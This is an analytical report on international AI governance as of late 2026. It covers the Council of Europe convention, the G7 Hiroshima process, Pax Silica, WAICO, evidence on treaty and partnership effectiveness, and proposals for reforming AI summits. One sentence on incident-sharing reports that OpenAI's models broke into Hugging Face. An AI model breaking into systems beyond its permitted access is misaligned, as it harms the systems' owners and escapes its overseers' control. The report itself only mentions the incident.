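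The Council of Europe began studying whether a treaty was feasible in 2019 and set up a drafting committee in 2022, according to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024). Its 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated the text. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), companies, civil society groups and academics attended as observers, so even this process was partly multistakeholder. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

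Signing a treaty mostly signals an intention to join it, and a state becomes a party only by ratifying it. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The Council of Europe counts all the G7 countries among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy did not sign in their own names, so the count is correct only if the EU's signature covers them.

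More than two years after the convention opened for signature, 20 states have signed it but none has ratified it, so it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention couldn't take effect before April 2027. The US signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so American ratification looks unlikely.

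If the convention takes effect, it will leave its parties a lot of choice. It applies fully to public authorities, but for private companies each party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" to the same end. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. Article 3 also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets states exempt work that protects national security. The research exclusion resembles the one in the EU's AI Act that has made it unclear whether the Act covers accidents during internal tests.

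The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Ratification therefore added little to the law that companies in Europe already faced, and most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses don't apply yet. The convention would matter more in a country with no AI law, because joining would oblige that country to adopt some measures. Few such countries have been quick to join.

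### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has done better than the UN or the Council of Europe at getting information out of companies. At least 20 developers have published reports on how they apply its code of conduct, using a reporting framework the OECD developed. By comparison, 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments and 12 published a safety framework. But the G7 reports require less commitment. A company can complete one by describing what it already does, while a safety framework is supposed to set out what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Companies also write the reports themselves, so the number of reports measures participation but not whether companies follow the code.

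The G7 process revised the reporting framework in May 2026, around a meeting of digital ministers. The new version includes more sources of data, and there are efforts to get developers to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Coordinating on categories would be useful because a regulator can't easily tell whether similar events are becoming more common if one company calls them "security breaches" and another calls them "unexpected behaviour".

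A month later the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts don't mention the Hiroshima process. It may simply have become routine work for officials, but a voluntary scheme depends more on political attention than a law does, because a company can stop reporting without penalty. The leaders did call for shared rules to protect children online, including rules on age-appropriate chatbots, and for coordinated action against AI-generated images of child abuse.

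The Bletchley agenda faded in much the same way after France took over as host of the AI summits. A forum can evidently shift to other topics even when companies are kept out of the decision, as they were with the G7's code.

### The American and Chinese groups

The US and China have also each started a group. Pax Silica, led by the US State Department, aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, ten more partners joined, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The US and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

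Pax Silica has no legal force, but it does have some funding. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three expected projects, each worth between $1 million and $50 million. It plans a digital platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that they can pass through customs faster. The platform will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities and could then extend to other members. The project is modest, but outsiders will be able to check whether it works, which isn't true of most of what the summits have announced.

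Several participants in the July discussion wondered what else Pax Silica offered, since it had published no framework or roadmap. Many of its signatories also wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to leading American models. They had reason to worry, because in June 2026, as Tucker and colleagues recount, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in every country. The government reversed the order after 18 days, but a non-binding declaration does not protect partner countries from another such order.

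China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement there less than a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to the Chinese state news agency report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

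WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, because its members are creating an organisation by treaty. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for the UN. None of these priorities requires members to restrict AI, even though the organisation is based on a treaty.

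WAICO had also barely started. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry described China as the first country to do so. A spokesman was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation.

By SESEC's list, ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories are African, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, and three more African countries joined within weeks. GPAI, the OECD's partnership, has said that it wants more African members but has only one. China has therefore quickly recruited African members, which GPAI has struggled to do. Participants in the July discussion were wrong to say that WAICO had few African members, though they may be right that it is "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. It is less certain what the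 African members will receive. The same participants thought that China had so far helped others build AI capacity more by releasing open models than through diplomacy, and SESEC asks whether members with little technology of their own will end up adopting Chinese standards.

The two groups overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, as do the US and Britain. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. A smaller country can easily join everything as long as nothing it joins demands much. If either group began to require members to use its own side's chips or standards, such countries would have to choose between them.

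### What the US and China have not agreed

The US has not joined WAICO or any other AI body led by China, and China is not in Pax Silica or the G7 and has not signed the Council of Europe's convention. The UN Dialogue and the New Delhi Declaration include both countries but create no legal duties. This is probably because each government has strong reasons to refuse limits that the other might evade, but little to lose from a discussion.

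Participants in the July discussion thought that distrust between the US and China was holding back cooperation on AI governance. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems. Their examples included reporting on AI risks that could spread through the financial system and responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so a dangerous one from either country would be a problem for both.

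These are sensible places to start, because both countries would benefit and neither would have to slow its AI development. But they are experts' suggestions, and the two governments have not agreed to discuss them. The participants also thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents, with incompatible American and Chinese rules making it harder to investigate an incident that crossed between the two systems.

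### How long agreement takes

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, show how slow governments can be when an agreement might restrict something they value. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments discussed the subject for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

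| Agreement | First step | Position in early December 2026 | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons talks | About 2013 | Governments have agreed to draft rules | Undecided |
| Council of Europe convention | Feasibility study, 2019 | 21 signatories, one known ratification | Binding on parties once in force |
| Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | At least 20 company reports, revised framework | None |
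| UN Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | One session held, one more planned | None |
| WAICO | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | 38 founding members, still being set up | Treaty, with few if any ratifications beyond China's |
| Pax Silica | Declaration, December 2025 | 24 signatories, pilot planned in Panama | None |

The agreements that progressed fastest required the least of their members. The Council of Europe's convention is a partial exception, since its drafting committee finished a binding text in only about two years. But the text excludes national defence, the subject that has held up the weapons talks, and the states that signed early have been slow to ratify it.

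The weapons talks are a pessimistic guide to AI governance as a whole, because armed forces see giving up a weapon as a direct loss, while a government would give up very little by accepting a rule on reporting AI incidents. The talks are a better guide to how long it might take to agree on limits to the most capable models, which the US and China both treat as a source of national power. AI changes so quickly that an agreement that took even half as long as the weapons talks could be out of date before it took effect.

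### Whether governments coordinate better alone

These cases give little reason to think that governments agree on binding rules more easily when they alone decide. Companies had no vote on any of these texts, and the results are still mostly voluntary. The obstacle seems to be the governments themselves, which counts against the view that AI summits produce weak declarations because companies have too much influence over them. Companies can still lobby governments in private, so they may have had some influence without a vote.

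Some state-led agreements have an advantage over summits because they can become binding later. The Council of Europe's convention will take effect without new negotiation if four more signatories ratify it, provided that enough of the ratifying states are Council of Europe members. The New Delhi Declaration would remain non-binding even if more countries endorsed it.

The most practical progress on coordination has come from officials working on narrow technical questions, often within a single country or bloc. California and New York have coordinated on how to define an AI incident, so that reports under their separate laws will be easier to compare. European standards bodies have approved the first of a set of standards that support the AI Act. In both cases a law already existed, and officials had to make it work for companies that operate in several places. International agreements rarely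 put officials under that kind of pressure, because few contain anything officials must carry out.

Sharing information about incidents would be a good test of whether governments can go further. G7 leaders discussed doing this at Évian in June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The EU then had to use its own law to question the companies involved, and none of the agreements described here obliged the American government to share what it knew.

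## What other international forums teach about design

The AI summits began only in 2023, so their record is too short to show which kinds of forum work over the long run. Studies of older treaties, partnerships and summits suggest that penalties and permanent staff help more than having many members. The studies also suggest that when governments keep most of their promises, it is often because the promises were easy to keep.

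### Treaties with and without penalties

Researchers have measured the effects of very few of the world's 250,000 or more treaties. Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, led the first attempt to combine the existing measurements, published in the journal PNAS in 2022. In his summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. A member of the team explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

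Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these other fields, enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion was associated with better results, but complaints procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not.

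This doesn't prove that enforcement caused the better results. Governments may accept penalties only when they already mean to comply, and the 53 treaties include only those whose effects somebody could measure. The findings on human rights are particularly unsettled. Hoffman's team linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, but *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, notes that results for human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. It cites an earlier analysis that found weak evidence that ratifying the convention increased measles vaccination.

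The penalties used in trade agreements would be hard to copy for AI. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partners' markets, but few governments could credibly punish the US or China. Companies are easier to penalise. The EU can fine a model's developer or take the model off the European market, so a large economy can enforce rules in a way that a summit can't, at least against companies that want to sell there.

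The team's findings on timing are more encouraging for summits. It found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification, and none that it could detect from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiations change how governments behave. If so, a summit could have some of the same effect without producing a treaty. But negotiators may take a text seriously only because it will be binding, and some governments probably sign treaties after they have begun to change their policies.

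### Voluntary schemes that include companies

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit, spent a decade studying 40 multistakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), its report on the research, concludes that the initiatives failed to hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse. They ranged from the Forest Stewardship Council to the Global Network Initiative, which deals with free expression and privacy online. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies.

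Of the 18 initiatives that could discipline a member, only 11 listed the members they had suspended or expelled. Most did not require unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no complaints procedure. Of those that published the make-up of their governing bodies, 98% included both companies and civil society, but only 13% included the people the standards were meant to protect. Because of these gaps, the initiatives could do little once companies were no longer committed to change, though they could achieve good results until then.

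Much of this evidence concerns the initiatives' procedures. Evidence of their effects is thin, partly because only five of the 20 oldest had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people concerned. This doesn't show that the others had no effect. Bennett Freeman, who co-founded the Global Network Initiative, made a different objection in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argued that the founders wanted to supplement governments where they would not act, never to replace them, and that the initiatives can be repaired. Freeman was defending his own work, but he conceded that it is "challenging to demonstrate direct positive impact".

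The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. MSI Integrity accepts that such forums are good places to learn, experiment and build trust, and Freeman wants them to work alongside regulation. On this view, the Seoul company commitments could be useful preparation for law but should not be treated as a substitute for it.

Most of the 40 initiatives cover farming, mining or consumer goods, where long supply chains make abuses easy to hide. AI has far fewer leading developers, so a small watchdog can read every developer's safety framework. But losing one developer also matters much more. A sustainable palm oil scheme can expel one grower and carry on, while a summit that excluded OpenAI or Google would lose a company it most needs to influence.

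The Global Network Initiative is probably the most useful model, because its member companies must show representatives of rights groups, investors and academics how they carry out its principles, and those representatives help decide whether the companies comply. The AI summits have no similar process, but one could be set up without a treaty if companies were willing to let outsiders judge them.

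### Staff, money and precise goals

The 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg launched hundreds of partnerships between governments, companies and civil society. Its organisers promoted them partly because they doubted that ordinary diplomacy would produce much. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report that more than five years later, about 38% of 340 of these partnerships had produced little or nothing measurable. Of those that had produced something, 42% were doing work not directly related to their stated goals. In all, 211 of the 340 were inactive, had no output or were not doing what they had said they would.

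Most of the Johannesburg partnerships had very few resources. Only 30% seemed to have staff, 23% had office space and 15% had a budget plan. Some partnerships elsewhere, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, have been very effective. The voluntary initiatives that governments took note of in New Delhi look a lot like the Johannesburg partnerships, and checking which have employees could be a first step in judging which will last. Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, is better equipped than most of the Johannesburg partnerships were.

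Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann (2011), in *Explaining Variation in the Effectiveness of Transnational Energy Partnerships*, tested whether good organisation or powerful members mattered more to a partnership's effectiveness. They used data on 46 energy partnerships and compared five of the most effective with five that were only modestly effective. Formal structures and procedures mattered most, although powerful partners may also have helped. The comparison covers only ten cases, and some of the effect may run the other way, because successful partnerships can more easily raise money for staff.

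GPAI had permanent staff, but governments still ignored much of its work, which suggests that organisation alone is not enough. Powerful members also probably matter more for AI than for energy. An energy partnership can install solar panels without the world's largest power companies, but a forum on advanced AI can't do much about models whose developers don't take part.

Pattberg and Widerberg also recommend precise goals, because nobody can check compliance with a vague one. This fits what happened after Seoul: the companies made much more progress on their precise promise than the ministers did on their vague one about risk thresholds.

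### High scores and easy promises

Governments seem to keep their G7 promises quite well, even though nobody can enforce them. The G7 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto, has checked these promises every year since 1996. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Unpaid analysts use public records to give each member 100% for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance and 0% for none. The average was 80%, down from at least 90% for each of the previous four summits. Two commitments on AI scored 88% each.

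But the AI promises required very little. One was to "sustain investments" in helping small businesses adopt AI, which a government could keep by continuing what it already did. The other was to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to draw up a joint roadmap for trade in critical minerals, including minimum standards, and no member fully complied with it. That promise resembles the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, since both required governments to agree on a common standard.

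In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties without much enforcement, but argued that this was often because the treaties asked them to do little more than they would have done anyway. The same problem affects the Seoul commitments of the three companies that already had frameworks. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also argued that deeper agreements would need more enforcement because they give states more reason to cheat.

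Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, used almost 14,000 assessments of G7 and G20 members to look for features that make a commitment more likely to be kept. Members fully met 62% of G7 commitments and 54% of G20 ones. In the G20, a meeting of ministers before the summit was associated with a 55% increase in compliance, and more binding language with a 37% increase. These must be changes in the odds, because the article's largest figure, 166%, would be impossible as a rise in probability. A 55% increase would therefore raise an average G20 commitment's chance of being fully met from 54% to roughly 65%.

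These effects look useful, but the full model explained only 7% to 8% of the variation in compliance. Rapson and Kirton say the rest may be due to unknown factors or pure chance. Ministers may also hold meetings on subjects where they already expect to make progress.

More surprisingly, G20 members had 40% lower odds of keeping a promise if it mentioned a date. This seems to contradict Seoul, where a deadline clearly affected when companies published their frameworks. The most likely explanation is that a promise with a date is easier to fail, because a government that acts late has not complied. Such a promise may also demand more. If so, a forum that wants its promises to matter should probably accept a lower compliance rate.

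The G7 studies are an imperfect guide to the AI summits. The same G7 members meet every year and expect to face each other again, while the AI summits change hosts and signatories. The G7 assessments also cover only a selection of promises. Scott reports in *G7 France* that leaders made 70 technology commitments in 2025, about two-thirds of them on AI, and that analysts had assessed only 22 on these subjects over the G7's history. Compliance with those 22 averaged 74%, close to the overall average of 78%, so there is little sign that governments treat technology commitments differently.

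### When soft law leads to hard law

Supporters of voluntary promises often hope that they will become law. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal published an influential account of this in 2000 (Snidal later co-wrote the Oxford memo on the AI summits). They call law "hard" when it is binding and precise and gives somebody, such as a court, the authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Governments tend to prefer it when a binding deal would take too long to negotiate, when they want to protect their sovereignty, or when they don't yet know how a rule would affect them. They have more reason to want hard law when others would be tempted to cheat and the cheating would do them a lot of harm.

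In later work, Abbott and Snidal described several ways to strengthen an agreement over time. Governments can begin with a binding but general treaty and add detail. They can begin with a few countries and admit more, or adopt a non-binding text and make it binding once they have seen how it works. Soft law can also stay soft permanently if it already does what governments want.

The World Health Organization has tried both a general treaty and a voluntary code. Its tobacco treaty let members add protocols on particular subjects. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes one on illicit trade, which was adopted in 2012 and came into force in 2018. The treaty was also very important when Uruguay defended a tobacco control measure before a tribunal. The organisation's code on recruiting health workers from other countries had much less effect. In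 *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, a study of four rich countries, most interviewees said the code had led to no significant change in policy. They had said much the same three years earlier. The study suggests that such agreements need incentives for participants, institutions that promote compliance, and well-funded groups that press for action.

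Safety frameworks went from company promises to a legal duty in California fairly quickly, much as the theory would predict. But this happened through domestic law, without a treaty. That could work because the leading developers are based in so few places that one state's law covers several of them.

The summit declarations have not moved closer to hard law on any of Abbott and Snidal's three criteria. They have never been binding, no body has authority to interpret them, and they have become less precise since Seoul.

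The theory gives less reason for hope about limits on AI development. A country that secretly ignored such a limit could gain a large advantage, so others would want a binding agreement with inspections. But the US and China would give up the most, so they are the least likely to accept one. Soft law could still help them prepare for one, for instance by settling how to test a model, but agreeing on tests wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat.

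### A core group and its critics

The best-developed proposal for the AI summits is to split them in two. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues recommend a core group to negotiate on advanced AI and an open track on AI in the public interest. Governments could qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, expert talent or regulation, or by having a leading developer in their jurisdiction. The memo lists 16 possible members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Leading companies would take part too, perhaps as observers. The host would set the agenda of the open track, which many more countries could join.

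There is some evidence that smaller groups do better. In the PNAS study, treaties seemed to have less effect as the number of negotiating countries grew, possibly because negotiators weaken a text to accommodate more positions. Poirier and Hoffman call this relationship only suggestive. Compliance is also higher in the G7 than in the G20, but G7 members have much more in common. Members of the smaller groups at Bletchley and Seoul also had more in common because those groups left out China, which the Oxford core group would include. We can therefore learn little from them about whether 16 governments with opposed interests could agree.

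The strongest objection is that the core group would exclude most of the world, including all of Africa and Latin America. Velasco and colleagues answer that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI issues. Their argument is reasonable for technical questions about models that only a few countries' companies can build, but much less convincing for risks, since a pandemic that started with an AI-designed virus would spread beyond the 16 members. Countries outside the core group might also see little reason to adopt standards they didn't help write.

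The memo calls for a periodic review of the membership criteria, but existing members would presumably decide whether to relax them. Reserving a few core seats for countries elected by the open track would partly address the objection and add only a few negotiators.

Including companies is a separate risk. MSI Integrity found that companies protected their own autonomy when they helped design and run the schemes meant to restrain them, which is a good reason to make companies observers only. Governments can consult them without giving them a vote, as the G7 leaders did in June 2026.

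Chatham House also favours smaller meetings, but it wants many of them instead of one core group. Experts or regional groups would develop and test solutions that larger gatherings could adopt later. Countries good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, would support this work. Its examples include work on technical standards and on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. This approach could start without an agreement between the US and China and could involve more regions, though Chatham House warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power.

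Persuading larger gatherings to adopt the results would be the difficult part. The network of AI safety institutes is already a small expert group, but outside evaluators can ignore its guidance. The Johannesburg partnerships show that a large collection of small projects can easily fade when few have staff. Chatham House itself accepts that many international efforts are "a non-starter" without American and Chinese support. A regional meeting can postpone seeking that support but eventually needs it.

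### Continuity between summits

The Oxford memo also proposes ways to keep each host from starting over. A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next and work with staff appointed by each host. Core members would vote on hosts two years in advance, rotating between regions, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan together. Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

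The studies give this part of the proposal fairly good support. Szulecki and colleagues found that organisation mattered most, and Rapson and Kirton found that ministerial meetings were associated with better compliance. A lasting team would probably have helped with the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul, at least by asking each government for a draft and reporting which ones had sent one. But it couldn't have made governments agree, and Velasco and colleagues themselves say that political will matters more than any particular design.

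In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues complain that the summits still rely on informal arrangements and agendas set by hosts. They again argue for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings. One of the memo's aims is partly met, because the United Arab Emirates already knows that it will host in 2028. India, Switzerland and the Emirates could start planning together now, without any formal change. But governments volunteer to host partly because they can promote their own priorities, and the memo includes the caveat that fixed rules could weaken that incentive.

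In a separate blog post, Velasco suggests giving companies, civil society and other groups equal representation on planning committees, while governments keep the final decision. He also suggests that working groups continue from one summit to the next. Equal representation would give civil society a say in choosing the themes, which it has mostly lacked, but MSI Integrity's findings suggest that equal numbers of seats don't produce equal influence. Poorer organisations still struggle to pay for the time and expertise that committee work requires.

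Outside organisations can check whether summit participants keep their promises without waiting for a secretariat. In *Building Momentum*, written after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI committed to tracking what participants had promised at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. It also planned regular online calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

Tracking compliance costs little money, and the G7 Research Group has shown that volunteers can keep it up for decades. Tracking alone may do little to improve compliance, since Poirier and Hoffman found no benefit from transparency or oversight without enforcement. A watchdog gave bad grades to the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, and several of them still published nothing. Because technology companies founded Partnership on AI, it would also need to publish its scoring method and let others dispute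 the results if it ran a tracker, as the G7 Research Group does. A tracker also needs promises that somebody can break, and the New Delhi Declaration contains few.

| Proposal | Source | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core group on advanced AI, with a separate open track | Velasco and colleagues | Treaties negotiated by fewer countries may work better | Excludes most countries |
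| Small lasting secretariat | Velasco and colleagues | Well-organised energy partnerships did best | GPAI had staff and still struggled |
| Technical meetings between summits | Velasco and colleagues | G7 and G20 promises did better after ministerial meetings | The model explains little of the variation |
| Small expert or regional meetings, scaled up later | Chatham House | Can start without the US and China | Needs their support eventually |
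| Public tracking of promises | Partnership on AI | The G7 Research Group has done it since 1996 | Transparency alone did not make treaties work better |

### What Switzerland has decided for Geneva

In August 2026, the Swiss government set the direction for the June 2027 Geneva AI Summit. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and there are two priorities: using AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it reliably and responsibly. The summit could discuss severe risks under the second priority, but the wording doesn't require it to.

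Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate, is in overall charge of the preparations. She ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of making an organisation work for many governments. Her tasks are to help define the summit's themes, attract senior participants and encourage any initiatives that result. Within the government, the department responsible for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work, together with the foreign and economic departments.

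Switzerland also wants to use the summit to promote its scientific, economic and diplomatic strengths, as earlier hosts did with theirs. None of the decisions reported so far creates a core group, a lasting secretariat or a way to check whether earlier promises were kept. The budget of nearly 6 million francs is for organising the event.

The government has also barred sponsors from influencing the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. This is sensible after critics complained about the prominence of business at two summits, but the rule doesn't cover everything a sponsor might want, such as exhibition space or a private meeting with a minister. Outsiders could judge the rule better if the organisers published each sponsor's name, what it paid and what it received in return.
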